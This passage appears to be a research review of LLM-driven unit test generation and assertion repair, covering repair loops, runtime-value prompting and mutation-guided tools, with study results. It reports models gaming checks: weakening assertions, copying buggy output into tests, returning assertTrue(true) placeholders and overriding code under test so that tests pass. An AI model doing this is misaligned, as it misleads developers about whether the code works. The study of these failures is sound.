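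In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 895 complex Java functions. GPT-5.4 produced an unusable test file 13.4% of the time, and Qwen3-Coder-30B 65.3% of the time. Each function was packaged to run on its own, which removes many of the problems that arise when testing inside a real project.

Across the four models and four ways of prompting them, 10.0% of the files did not compile, 4.9% stopped on an unexpected exception, and 4.4% contained an assertion that did not match the program's behavior. Shi and colleagues call the last group "wrong oracles" because they treat the original functions as correct. If any of those functions had a bug, some of these assertions may have been correct.

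The causes are hard to tell apart even by hand. Konstantinou and colleagues traced several failures to badly configured mocks, which are stand-ins for other parts of the program, but found it hard to distinguish a bad prefix from a bad assertion. A repair loop can also edit the wrong part of the test. In *SPARC*, some C tests expected the wrong number of memory allocations. The repair step kept editing the cleanup code instead of the expected number and fixed none of these tests.

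### Narrowing down the cause

A few checks can rule out some causes before the model edits anything:

1. Compile the test. A compilation error says nothing about whether the expected value is right.
2. Run the test several times. If the result changes, the test probably depends on something unstable, such as the time or the order of a set.
3. Find the line where the test stopped. An exception in the prefix points to faulty setup or a crash in the program, and the assertion has not yet checked anything.
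4. If the program has recently changed, run the test on the old version too.
5. Look for the expected value in a requirement or the documentation.

Haroon and colleagues used the fourth check to sort failures after a code change. If a test also failed on the original program, they attributed the failure to a badly written test. If it passed there and ran the changed code, they attributed the failure to the change. A builder still has to determine whether the change was deliberate. A test that fails on both versions may still be correct, because the bug could be older than the change.

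### When it is reasonable to blame the test

Most loops skip this diagnosis and assume that the test is wrong. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (Lee, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, MockMill, which writes Java tests for classes that a project's existing tests replace with mocks. By default, MockMill's repair loop treats every failure as a problem with the test.

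Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this design assumes regression testing, and say users can inspect failing tests if they suspect a bug. But MockMill's repair prompt forbids explanations and comments, so a model that suspects a bug has no way to report it. The prompt also requires a significant change of approach on repeated attempts, which discourages the model from keeping a correct assertion.

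Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how much the builder trusts the program. Let b be the probability that the program gets the tested behaviour wrong, and c the probability that the model's expected value is right. If these are independent, and we leave out cases where both are wrong, the share of failures that point to a bug is

bc / (bc + (1 − b)(1 − c)).

For mature code with b = 2% and a model with c = 80%, only 8% of failures point to a bug, so blaming the test is usually right. For newly written code with b = 30%, the share is 63%. The share also rises as models improve, reaching 28% for mature code when c is 95%. A default that suited older models and mature code may therefore be a bad choice for a new model testing code that an agent has just written.

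A failing assertion doesn't prove that the code has a bug. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) took 36 real Java bugs and the tests that had exposed them, removed the assertions, and asked two older models to write new ones. When the prompt included the whole faulty class, 71% of the attempts failed on the buggy version, but only 54% of all attempts both failed there and passed on the fixed version. About a quarter of the failures therefore also occurred on correct code. The share of false alarms would be higher in ordinary use, because every test in this experiment was already known to trigger a bug.

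### Tests that endorse a bug

Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, showed what happens when a tool blames the test for a failure caused by a faulty program. They collected 287 faulty student programs from four assignments in an introductory Python course, along with a reference solution for each assignment. Three tools then wrote tests for the faulty programs. GitHub Copilot wrote tests without running them. CoverAgent discarded tests that failed and discouraged the model from writing similar ones, while CoverUp sent failing tests back to the model for repair.

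In the table, a test exposes the bug if it fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference solution. It endorses the bug if it does the opposite.

| | Copilot | CoverAgent | CoverUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final test suites | 287 | 287 | 91 |
| Final suites that exposed the bug | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Final suites that endorsed the bug | 12 | 171 | 62 |
| Rejected candidates that exposed the bug | – | 470 | 400 |
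| Rejected candidates that failed on both programs | – | 1,296 | 235 |

CoverUp produced no suite for 196 programs, so its 62 endorsing suites are 68% of the suites it finished but only 22% of the programs. A tool could reject several candidates for one program, so the 470 rejected candidates can't be expressed as a share of the 287 programs. Among the rejected candidates, 27% of CoverAgent's and 63% of CoverUp's exposed the bug, which means CoverUp was wrong more often than not when it blamed the test.

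The contrast with Copilot is somewhat exaggerated because the results are for whole suites. If a Copilot suite contained one assertion that matched the buggy behavior and another that caught the bug, the suite failed on both programs and was not counted among the 12.

Mathews and Nagappan also tried the tools on bugs from well-known projects. In SymPy, a mathematics library, the Morse code for the digit 1 lacked its leading dot for more than three years. CoverAgent and CoverUp both discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

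An assertion can be strong even when it checks for a buggy result. In another of their examples, `find_sum(a, b)` returns `a + b + 1`, and a Copilot test asserts that `find_sum(1, 2)` equals 4. This exact check would fail after almost any change to the function, including the bug fix.

#### Endorsed faults in large projects

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied the problem in three large Python projects: SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They planted small faults in 145 past pull requests and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model-written test could detect. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the faulty code and up to six turns to write a test that passed and covered the changed lines.

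| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Exposed the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passed on faulty and correct code | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Failed on faulty and correct code | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that asserted the faulty behavior were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that exposed it. Existing tools would deliver even fewer exposing tests, because they discard tests that still fail after the last turn, whereas Charoosaei and colleagues deliberately kept them. Some early drafts may also have exposed a fault before feedback led the model to change them.

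Between 37% and 57% of the endorsing tests expected an exception, compared with 3% to 9% of the exposing ones. In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call with default settings crashed, and the generated test passed only if the call crashed.

To see how long such tests last, Charoosaei and colleagues planted the same faults in later versions of each project. At the end of the study period, between 83% and 91% of the endorsing tests still passed with their fault present. A developer's own test caught the fault at some point in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases.

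The faults were artificial, and the selection favoured ones that are hard to notice, so these rates don't measure how many generated tests in a typical project assert buggy behaviour. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and newer ones have surpassed it. But the loop had the same flaw as the older tools, since it accepted a test only if it passed on the existing code.

### The case for automatic repair

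When the program is correct, automatic repair saves many useful tests, and *YATE* provides the best evidence for it. YATE repairs failing assertions in a fixed order:

1. It copies observed values into the assertion and reverses failed true/false checks.
2. If the test throws an exception, it rewrites the test to expect that exception, unless the exception suggests a badly configured mock. If an expected exception never came, it reverses that check too.
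3. It sends whatever remains to the model with the error log, up to three times by default.

The model therefore edits only the assertions that the rules can't fix, which gives it fewer chances to swap an exact comparison for a null check. In an experiment on 393 Java classes with GPT-4o-mini, YATE killed 41.39% of mutants, compared with 31.89% when plain re-prompting replaced these steps.

Stronger assertions probably explain only a small part of that difference. YATE's developers removed failing tests before measuring, so getting more tests to pass also exercises more of the program. Without YATE's rules, line coverage also fell, from 60.7% to 49.3%, and coverage depends mainly on the prefixes. Dividing the mutation score by line coverage gives 0.68 with the rules and 0.65 without them, which suggests that most of the benefit came from keeping more tests.

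Whenever the program is wrong, the same rules change the test to accept the bug. If `add` loses the connection, YATE's first rule changes the expected count from 1 to 0, and the test then passes only if the manager loses connections. The exception rule is even more suspect, because many of the tests that accepted bugs in Charoosaei and colleagues' study expected an exception.

### Rules for permitted edits

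#### Repair compilation without touching the assertion

The case for repairing compilation errors is even stronger than for repairing assertions. YATE's mutation score fell to 30.94% when its developers replaced its compilation repair with plain re-prompting. None of the common errors Shi and colleagues list, such as private fields, unknown names and mismatched types, is a reason to change what the test expects. If the error is inside the assertion, the loop can lock the comparison and the expected value and let the model correct a name or a type.

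The loop should also forbid the model from replacing the code under test. In the Java projects that Konstantinou and colleagues studied, 4% to 6% of the generated files contained extra classes or interfaces. In some cases, the model added them to override existing code instead of fixing the test.

*Library-Aware Doubles and Iterative Repair for Large Language Model-Generated Unit Tests* (Bach, Razafindranto and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with restrictions of this kind, built for AMD's openSIL C firmware. The model may add code only in marked parts of a template, must not redefine any function on a list, and makes small edits in response to the build log. Even with these restrictions, the loop produced tests that compiled for 73 of 76 functions. Bach and colleagues did not measure how many faults the assertions would detect.

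#### Correct the value but keep the form of the check

Changing `assertEquals(1, n)` to `assertEquals(0, n)` keeps the comparison exact, and a reviewer can easily see what changed. For a regression test of trusted code, a loop can reasonably make this edit without approval, but it should first rerun the program to check that the value is stable. For new code, the loop should only propose the observed value, because if the code has a bug, copying its output would make the test expect the wrong result.

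#### Reject edits that lower strength

A loop can reject an edit if the new assertion detects fewer faults than the old one. It can compare the text of the two assertions for a quick check and run both against mutants for a slower one. This would have stopped ChatAssert from accepting `assertNotNull(cm)`.

Some assertions should be weakened, though. If the first draft of a test requires the items of a set to appear in a particular order, the right repair is to stop checking the order. The loop should allow such an edit if the model can cite a reason in the documentation.

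This rule is risky without the others. If a model can't weaken an assertion, the easiest remaining way to make it pass is to copy the program's output into it. A builder who adopts only this rule may replace weak assertions with strong ones that require buggy output.

#### Report a failure that the loop cannot resolve

When a test generator has to return something, it may return a placeholder that doesn't test the code. Shi and colleagues included the generator Panta in their comparison and limited it to one repair per task. In 1,073 of 3,580 cases, it returned a test whose only assertion was `assertTrue(true)`. They excluded these placeholders, but a system that counted passing tests would have recorded them as successes.

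A useful report would include the expected value, the observed value, the reason for the expectation and the repairs the loop has tried. The main objection is that people would spend time on false alarms. In Shi and colleagues' data, about 44 test files in every 1,000 had an assertion that disagreed with the program, and another 49 stopped on an exception. People could manage to review that many for an important library, but it is probably too many for code that nobody plans to keep.

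#### Require a specification or a second judge before changing expected behaviour

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) takes the test prefix from an existing generated test and has a model write the assertion from a plain-language description of the task, so that faulty code doesn't shape the expected value. If the finished test hits a runtime error, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it.

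There is some evidence that this works. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, asked five models to write oracles for ten real Java bugs from a business requirement alone, with no source code. The oracles agreed more often with the requirement than with the program, although results varied widely between bugs and models. Ma wrote each requirement after comparing the buggy code with the fix, so it described exactly the behaviour that mattered and was more helpful than most real documentation.

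If there is no specification, a second model could judge whether the expected value should change. Older models were poor at this. In Konstantinou and colleagues' earlier study of generated oracles, four models judged assertions given the whole class and its documentation, and were right 57% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Codestral, a model specialised in code, accepted most correct assertions but rejected fewer than half of the wrong ones when the code was sound.

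Newer models are probably better judges, but a builder should still withhold the program's code and output from them, since both can bias a judge towards treating what the program does as correct. The builder should give the judge the requirement, the inputs and the original names of the tests and variables. If the judge can't decide, the builder should refer the question to a person.

#### Keep the test author and the code author separate

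An agent that misunderstands a requirement can make the same mistake in both the program and its test. Sion and April tested whether tests from a separate author help, using three small web services with 46 planted faults. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each service and its own tests. A second copy of the model, which had not seen that work, wrote tests from the specification, then added more while able to see the code.

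The original author's tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average, and the second copy's tests detected 95.4%. The second copy did better on only 11 faults, the original author did better on one, and they did equally well on the other 34. GPT-5.5 in the same role also detected 85.1%, so a fresh start helped more here than a different company's model. However, the comparison involves just one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the task.

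This experiment shows that a separate author can write more thorough tests, but not that those tests catch an agent's real mistakes, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote no faulty programs. The original author had mostly implemented the subtle rules correctly without testing them.

Sion and April also forbid the test author from repairing the program. When a test fails, the code author receives the input, the observed behaviour and the requirement that the program appears to break, but not the test itself. The code author may reject a complaint that contradicts the specification.

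This right to object proved useful when Sion and April's test runner had a bug. It called every test without arguments, so 282 tests failed on every program, including the reference solution. In one run, the code author worked out the cause and refused to change its correct program. Even after Sion and April fixed the runner, a rule that blocked release on any failing test would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. A failing test from a separate author should therefore be investigated before anyone concludes that the code is wrong.

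### How many repairs to allow

The average gains that Kiecker and colleagues report can be compounded to estimate roughly how many repairs to allow. In their plain chat loop for Java tests, about 79% of the tasks completed within ten repairs were complete by the third repair, and about 89% by the fourth. For CASCADE, another test-writing tool, about 99% were complete by the third. They did not repeat every run, so small differences between these figures mean little.

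Three or four repairs is therefore a sensible upper limit, but Kiecker and colleagues measured only completion, so the best limit for assertion strength could be lower.

Separate retry limits for compilation errors and failed assertions would make more sense than a single limit. If the assertion is locked, a loop can safely make three or four attempts to fix compilation errors. A failed assertion might get one or two attempts before the loop reports it, since each extra attempt is another chance to copy a bug into the assertion. These numbers are a judgement, not an experimental result, so a builder should record which attempt produced each accepted assertion and compare assertion strength across attempts.

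## Giving the model runtime facts before it writes

In a repair loop, the model sees what the program returned only after an assertion has failed. *Chat-like Asserts Prediction with the Support of Large Language Model* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for Python tests that extracts the actual value from a failed assertion and gives the model one chance to correct the assertion. With this feedback, 62% of the assertions were equivalent to the developers' own, compared with 46% without it.

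A tool could instead run the program first, give the model the resulting values, and have it write the assertion once. The model then has no failed assertion to loosen.

Testers observed programs in this way before they had language models. *Automatic Test Improvement with DSpot* (Danglot, Vera-Pérez and colleagues, 2018) describes a Java tool that runs a test, records what each object's getter methods return, and writes assertions that expect those values. Unlike a language model, which can choose what to look at, DSpot can't determine which values matter, so it keeps the new tests that raise the mutation score.

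### How DCAware works

Li and colleagues built DCAware as an alternative to ChatAssert. It takes a Java test with a working prefix and no assertion, and works in four steps:

1. DCAware trims the source code. It keeps the full focal method and every method that the prefix calls, but removes the bodies of other methods in those classes. From the test class, it keeps the setup and helper methods and removes the bodies of the other tests, which might give away the answer.
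2. The model reads the trimmed code and lists the values it needs. These can be variables, expressions or calls to methods that don't change anything.
3. DCAware inserts a harmless line, `int __breakpoint__ = 0;`, runs the test to that point and has the Java debugger evaluate each query. If a query fails, DCAware records the error message and continues with the rest.
4. The model receives the trimmed code and the values, and writes one assertion. The prompt includes the rules against fragile checks that Li and colleagues also tried in ChatAssert. DCAware does not repair the result.

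For the connection test, DCAware produced `assertEquals(1, cm.count(poolKey))` in 3.4 seconds, while ChatAssert took 30 seconds to produce its null check. The trimmed test class includes the declaration of `poolKey`, so the model didn't have to guess the key.

The model's queries often fail. GPT-5-mini averaged 7.4 successful queries and 3.2 failed ones per test, and Qwen3-Coder-30B averaged 4.8 and 2.2. For about one test in ten, no query succeeded, which left the model with only the trimmed code and error messages.

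### The web-server case

One of the 500 tests comes from NanoHTTPD, a small Java web server. The prefix removes a required key from a request, sends the request to the server and stores the reply in `handshakeResponse`. The server should reject the request.

Li and colleagues first put the values of all local variables into the prompt. Java printed the server's reply as its class name followed by `@531f4093`, which doesn't show whether the server rejected the request. The model wrote an assertion about the reply object itself. That assertion killed neither of the two mutants that the human-written one kills.

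With DCAware, the model asked for the reply's status, and the debugger returned 400, the standard code for a bad request. The model then wrote an assertion that killed both mutants:

```java
assertEquals(Status.BAD_REQUEST, handshakeResponse.getStatus());
```

The reply contained the status in both conditions, but reading it required a method call, and a list of local variables doesn't include the results of method calls.

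### Results and cost

| Model | Method | Pass rate | Kill Golden | Shared Kill Golden | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Single prompt | 55.0 | 50.76 | 92.77 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | ChatAssert | 68.4 | 59.00 | 87.54 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | DCAware | 80.8 | 73.20 | 93.72 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Single prompt | 61.4 | 54.58 | 91.65 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatAssert | 73.2 | 61.56 | 86.31 | 51.1 |
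| GPT-5-mini | DCAware | 88.2 | 78.17 | 92.83 | 11.8 |

DCAware scored best on all three quality measures with both models. In a smaller check with GPT-5, its pass rate was 92.2% and its Kill Golden score was 82.2%.

DCAware's lead over the single prompt on shared tests is only about one point, or roughly 2% of what the assertions contribute beyond `assertTrue(true)`, and could be due to chance. Its clearer advantage is that many more tests pass, without the loss of strength that came with ChatAssert's extra passes.

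With GPT-5-mini, DCAware cost 87 cents for all 500 tests, a little over a quarter of ChatAssert's $3.13. About four fifths of the saving came from shorter output, because the model wrote an average of 164 tokens per test instead of 1,942. DCAware still cost about 12 times as much as the single prompt, and Li and colleagues did not compare it with running that prompt 12 times and keeping the best result.

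### Which facts mattered

Li and colleagues also tested the trimmed source and the runtime values separately:

| Model | Facts in the prompt | Pass rate | Crashed or did not compile | Ran but failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Neither (single prompt) | 55.0 | 21.6 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Runtime values | 64.0 | 21.6 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Trimmed source | 72.4 | 6.0 | 21.6 |
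| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Both | 80.8 | 7.4 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | Neither (single prompt) | 61.4 | 21.4 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Runtime values | 77.4 | 18.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Trimmed source | 80.4 | 5.8 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | Both | 88.2 | 4.2 | 7.6 |

The trimmed source mainly prevented crashes and compilation errors, while the runtime values mainly prevented wrong assertions. This makes sense because a method's signature shows how to call it and a runtime value shows what it returns.

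Runtime values raised Qwen's pass rate by 9.0 points without the trimmed source and by 8.4 points with it. For GPT-5-mini, the gains were 16.0 and 7.8 points. Both models gained more when they had less code to read, so the pass rates don't really support Li and colleagues' argument that the model queries the debugger "blindly" without the trimmed source.

Within the trimmed source, the class under test mattered most. Removing everything in it except the focal method lowered the pass rate by 6 to 7 points, compared with about 4 points for removing the test class and about 2 for removing the other called methods.

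This seems to conflict with *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?* (Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues, 2025), which found that adding either class made little difference across 13,866 assertions. But the researchers added whole classes without trimming them and measured success by textual overlap with the developer's assertion, so a correct assertion in different words counted as a failure.

#### Selected values and complete dumps

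A dump of local variables can steer the model towards a poor check, as the web-server case suggests. With GPT-5-mini, adding the dump to the trimmed source raised the pass rate but lowered assertion strength. Letting the model choose its own queries raised both, and Shared Kill Golden was about 1.5 points higher than with the trimmed source alone.

Li and colleagues blame the irrelevant data in the dump. But the effect depends on the model, because the same dump left Qwen's pass rate unchanged and slightly raised its strength.

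*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) found a similar pattern when models repaired programs instead of tests. On a coding benchmark, 1,014 failures remained after five rounds of ordinary repair. Showing the model the variable values from one failing test fixed 299 of them, showing the values from every failing test fixed 261, and fresh attempts with no feedback fixed 227. On a benchmark of algorithmic problems, the values gave no advantage over fresh attempts.

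Their explanation uses mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let L be the faulty line, b the pass/fail verdict, y the value the program returned, and τ the full record of the run. Then

I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ).

The full record contains at least as much information about the fault as the returned value, because it includes that value. But a model may extract less information from a long record than from a short one, so a tool that selects values can work better than one that supplies them all.

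Engineers reached the same conclusion with NL2Test, a tool for testing web services at a large internet company. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (You, Dong et al., 2026) advises builders to give the model "selected evidence, not the whole trace". NL2Test records the service's real responses, and the model proposes which fields to check. Ordinary code then confirms that each field exists and substitutes variables for identifiers that change between runs. DCAware instead tells the model in its prompt to avoid such values, which is a weaker safeguard.

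Engineers adopted 85.4% of the 3,196 tests that NL2Test produced in nine months, so they found the tests useful. But You et al. did not measure how many faults the assertions would detect.

### Missing facts as a cause of weak assertions

The version of DCAware with trimmed source and no runtime values is the best evidence that missing facts matter. It writes each assertion without running the program and never repairs the assertion afterward, yet it beat ChatAssert on both main measures, pass rate and Kill Golden. The margins were 4.0 and 6.9 points with Qwen, and 7.2 and 8.7 points with GPT-5-mini.

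Many of the failures that ChatAssert tries to repair are therefore avoidable. A loop can weaken an assertion only after a failure, so preventing failures with better facts leaves fewer chances to weaken assertions.

Missing facts can lead a model to write weak assertions even without a test-repair loop. Molinelli and colleagues read 79 model-written assertions from four projects. When a developer had checked for exact text that was hard to predict, such as a long encoded string, the models tended to write a correct but weaker check, such as one based on a collection's size. A debugger query could have supplied the exact text.

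But runtime facts aren't always enough to produce a strong assertion. When testing a search for the game "Dota2", NL2Test checked only that the list of results was not empty, while the engineer's version also checked that the result's title contained "Dota2". NL2Test had the recorded response, but the test description didn't mention checking the title. Of the eight tests that narrowly missed matching the engineers' versions, six had missing or incorrect assertions.

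Missing facts probably explain much of the weakness in ChatAssert's assertions, though how much remains unclear.

### When the observed value is wrong

DCAware assumes that the program is correct, so, like other tools, it can produce assertions that treat bugs as correct behavior. If a bug made `add` lose the connection, the debugger would report a count of 0, and the model could write an assertion that expects 0.

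Giving the model runtime values before it writes is in one respect worse than a repair loop, because the test may never fail. If the model writes `assertEquals(1, cm.count(poolKey))` without knowing that the call returns 0, the test fails and a careful loop can report the failure. A model that has already been given the 0 may assert that value instead.

One possible remedy, untested in DCAware, is to ask the model for predictions before the debugger runs. DCAware already has the model list its queries, so the same request could ask for the expected answer to each one and the reason for it. The tool could then show the developer where the debugger's answers differ from the predictions before the model writes the assertion.

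*Agent-Based Test Assertion Generation via Diverse Perspective Aggregation* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AssertMate, a tool that predicts expected values instead of reading them from a run. It first uses program analysis to decide what to check. The model then predicts the value in three ways: from the code, from similar examples and by step-by-step reasoning. AssertMate uses a final prompt to pick the best candidate.

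AssertMate had a bug detection rate of 46% on a benchmark of real Java bugs, compared with 37% for ChatAssert with its repair loop switched off. Only 60% of AssertMate's assertions passed, so a builder would have many failures to sort through. AssertMate's predictions also draw on the code, so they can still reflect a bug in that code.

### Practical limits

Li and colleagues tested DCAware only on Java tests that already had a working prefix and needed one assertion. A test that should check both a connection count and a status would need an extended version of DCAware. DCAware also has to attach a debugger to the running test, which may be difficult in projects that use many mocks or run several tasks at once.

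A query can also change the program it is meant to observe. If a query calls a method that removes an item from a queue, the queue will be shorter for later queries. DCAware's prompt forbids such calls, but the tool doesn't strictly enforce the rule. Li and colleagues searched the finished assertions for method names that suggest a change, such as those starting with `set` or `remove`, and flagged 8 of 500 for each model. Some of those calls may be harmless, but a search by name can miss harmful ones, and this one did not cover the debugger queries.

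### Adding a short repair step

DCAware leaves some failures that a restricted repair step could address. With Qwen, 37 of the 500 tests crashed or did not compile, and another 59 ran but failed. With GPT-5-mini, 21 crashed or did not compile, and 38 ran but failed. Repairing all of them would raise the pass rate by 19 points for Qwen and 12 for GPT-5-mini, though some probably have no good repair.

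The tool may not need the model to fix compilation errors. *Context Matters* (2026) describes CATGen, a test generator whose developers at first sent compilation errors back to the model for several rounds. They later added program analysis, which uses the project's type and method information to fix problems such as missing imports. CATGen can also add default assertions as a fallback. Anyone who copies this feature should label the tests that use it, or they will count as real checks.

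If an assertion fails even though the model has seen runtime values, the value it checks may change from run to run, so the tool should first repeat the observation, as *Small-Amp* (2021) does before it writes any assertion. If the value is stable, the debugger can evaluate the exact expression in the failed assertion, and the model can correct the expected value without changing the comparison.

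*From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) uses a similar restriction to build a benchmark. A model uses captured runtime values to rewrite assertions, with instructions to keep the original comparison operators and structure, and gets up to three attempts. Those rewrites start from existing assertions, whereas DCAware would have only the model's first draft. If that draft is a null check, keeping its form would keep the assertion weak, so the tool would need to check the draft's strength before requiring the model to keep its form.

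## Feeding undetected faults back to the model

A repair loop that stops at the first pass accepts a null check as readily as a check for the exact value. Some tools therefore continue after a test passes. They give the model a copy of the program with a fault the test missed, and request a test that passes on the real program and fails on the copy. This rules out assertions that always fail, as well as those like `assertTrue(true)` that would pass on both versions.

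### The loop step by step

The published tools differ in detail, but most follow roughly this procedure:

1. Have the model write a test.
2. Run it on the program. If it doesn't compile or pass, repair it or discard it.
3. Run the passing tests on a set of mutants and list the survivors.
4. Pick one survivor, and send the model the current tests and the difference between the program's code and the mutant's.
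5. Ask for a test that passes on the program and fails on that mutant.
6. Run the new test on both. If either result is wrong, return the results to the model and let it try again, up to a limit.
7. Run the accepted test on the other survivors, cross off any that it kills, and go back to step 4.
8. Stop when no mutants survive, when every survivor has had its turn, or when the budget runs out.

Suppose the connection test ends with `assertNotNull(cm)`. It passes, so ChatAssert would stop here. In the new loop, all five mutants of the connection manager survive, and the tool sends one of them back with a difference such as this:

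```diff
  void add(Connection conn) {
-     store(conn);
  }
```

To fail on this mutant, the test has to check something that `add` changes. The model might write `assertTrue(n > 0)`, where `n` is the count under `poolKey`. This assertion kills three of the five mutants. The tool then sends back the mutant that stores the connection twice. The natural assertion to distinguish it from the real program is `assertEquals(1, n)`, which kills all five.

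The loop would also send back `assertEquals(0, cm.count("default"))`, the mechanical repair that looks exact but passes when `add` stores nothing.

However, undetected faults don't supply missing facts. If the model has never seen the declaration of `poolKey`, the difference can show that the test should check the count, but not which key to use.

### MuTAP and MutGen

*Effective Test Generation Using Pre-trained Large Language Models and Mutation Testing* (Moradi Dakhel, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to put surviving mutants into a language model's prompt. Its tool, MuTAP, writes tests for Python functions. One example is `any_int`, which returns true if its three inputs are integers and one of them equals the sum of the other two. The model's first tests killed six of ten mutants. One survivor had a fault in the comparison between the middle input and the sum of the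 others, a case no test had tried. After MuTAP added this mutant to the prompt, the model wrote two more assertions, one of which killed it. Repeating this with other survivors raised the total killed to nine.

MuTAP's average mutation score was 93.57%. Its tests also detected up to 468 more of the 1,710 faulty human-written programs than the other methods' tests did. The second result is better evidence because MuTAP directly optimizes the mutation score but had no access to the human mistakes. Both of its models, Codex and Llama 2, are long out of date.

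*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MutGen, a Java tool that lists many mutants in one prompt. Each entry gives the changed line, the type of change, and whether the existing tests ran that line. In one example, a function checks dates written as month, day and year. For April, it rejects any day below 1, while one mutant also rejects day 1. A test that uses day 0 doesn't detect the mutant, because both versions reject that day. The test that kills the mutant is `assertTrue(validDate("04-01-2025"))`.

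With a plain prompt, the model's tests for this function had a mutation score of 53%, and four rounds of follow-up requests didn't raise it. MutGen's tests scored 70% on the first attempt and 100% after two iterations.

Mutant feedback doesn't account for all of that difference. MutGen also replaces the comments in the code with a short summary and repairs failed tests. Across 204 functions from two benchmarks, it scored 89.5% and 89.1%, compared with 77.9% and 69.9% for the plain prompt. When Wang and colleagues removed one component at a time, removing the summary lowered the score the most.

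Galitianu's thesis also returned surviving mutants to the model. It is the closest match to the problem in ChatAssert because it held the test prefix fixed, whereas MuTAP and MutGen can raise their scores by adding new inputs as well as by writing stricter assertions.

### ACH at Meta

Meta's tool ACH starts from a particular worry. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, used it to look for gaps in the privacy tests of the company's Android apps. ACH works in three stages, all with the same model, Llama 3.1 70B:

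1. The model reads about a past privacy bug and plants a similar one in a class. ACH keeps the mutant only if it builds and passes the existing tests, so every mutant it keeps is already a survivor.
2. The model judges whether the mutant really behaves differently from the original.
3. The model writes extra tests that should fail on the mutant and pass on the original. ACH runs them to confirm this before an engineer sees them.

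From 10,795 classes, ACH produced 4,660 mutants that it classified as real faults, and 571 tests that each killed one of them. Of those tests, 277 covered no new lines, so TestGen-LLM, Meta's coverage-based tool, would have rejected them.

Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed, although they considered only 36% relevant to privacy. Messenger engineers accepted 90% and WhatsApp engineers about 55%, and Foster and colleagues suspect the gap comes from different standards on the two teams. An acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of how many bugs the tests will catch.

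Meta's *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025) reported that the company was extending ACH to other languages and other kinds of fault. A later deployment report, *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives a rough idea of how often such tests fail in practice. Its authors generated tests for existing code and ran them on the next proposed change. About 0.8% of ACH's tests failed, compared with 0.9% of TestGen-LLM's. This doesn't show an advantage for ACH, but it isn't strong evidence against one, since many of the failures came from changes that the engineers intended.

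### Asking for a hypothesis first

A model might write better tests if it first had to explain how a mutant differs from the program. *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues, 2025) tried this on 7,380 mutants from ten Python projects. The model predicted an input on which the program and the mutant would behave differently, then wrote a small experiment. The tool ran the experiment on both, and the model drew a conclusion before writing the test.

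The comparison included a single prompt and a plain loop that only returned the results of each failed attempt. All the methods used GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Approximate mutation score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 60% | $5 |
| Plain loop | 80% | $37 |
| Hypotheses, no worked example | 80% | $52 |
| Hypotheses, one worked example | 80% | $59 |

The loop helped a great deal, but the hypotheses raised the cost without improving the results. Most of the successful tests appeared within three or four attempts, much as Kiecker and colleagues found for ordinary repair. Newer models reason at length without special instructions, so builders have even less reason to require hypotheses.

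### AdverTest: one model against another

In MuTAP and MutGen, a conventional tool makes the mutants by fixed rules. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes AdverTest, in which one agent writes tests and another writes mutants that those tests miss. After each round, the mutant writer adds faults on lines that no test runs and on lines where earlier mutants survived. The test writer always has the last turn, so the process never ends with new mutants that it hasn't tried to kill.

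AdverTest's tests detected 66.6% of 200 real bugs from open-source Java projects. HITS, the best competing tool based on a language model, detected 61.4%, and EvoSuite, which uses a search algorithm instead of a language model, detected 44.4%. Across the combined results from two models, AdverTest caught 95 bugs that HITS missed, and HITS caught 57 that AdverTest missed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. AdverTest took about eight minutes and cost about 27 cents per method, roughly half the time and two thirds of the cost of HITS.

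One of the bugs was in JFreeChart, a charting library. The code crashed when a block on the left of a chart was wider than the space available. All the tools tested this layout code, but neither the competing tools nor AdverTest's first tests tried a block that wide. Two of AdverTest's mutants then broke the calculation that handles this case, for instance by replacing `Math.max` with `Math.min`. The test writer could kill them only by using a block wider than the container.

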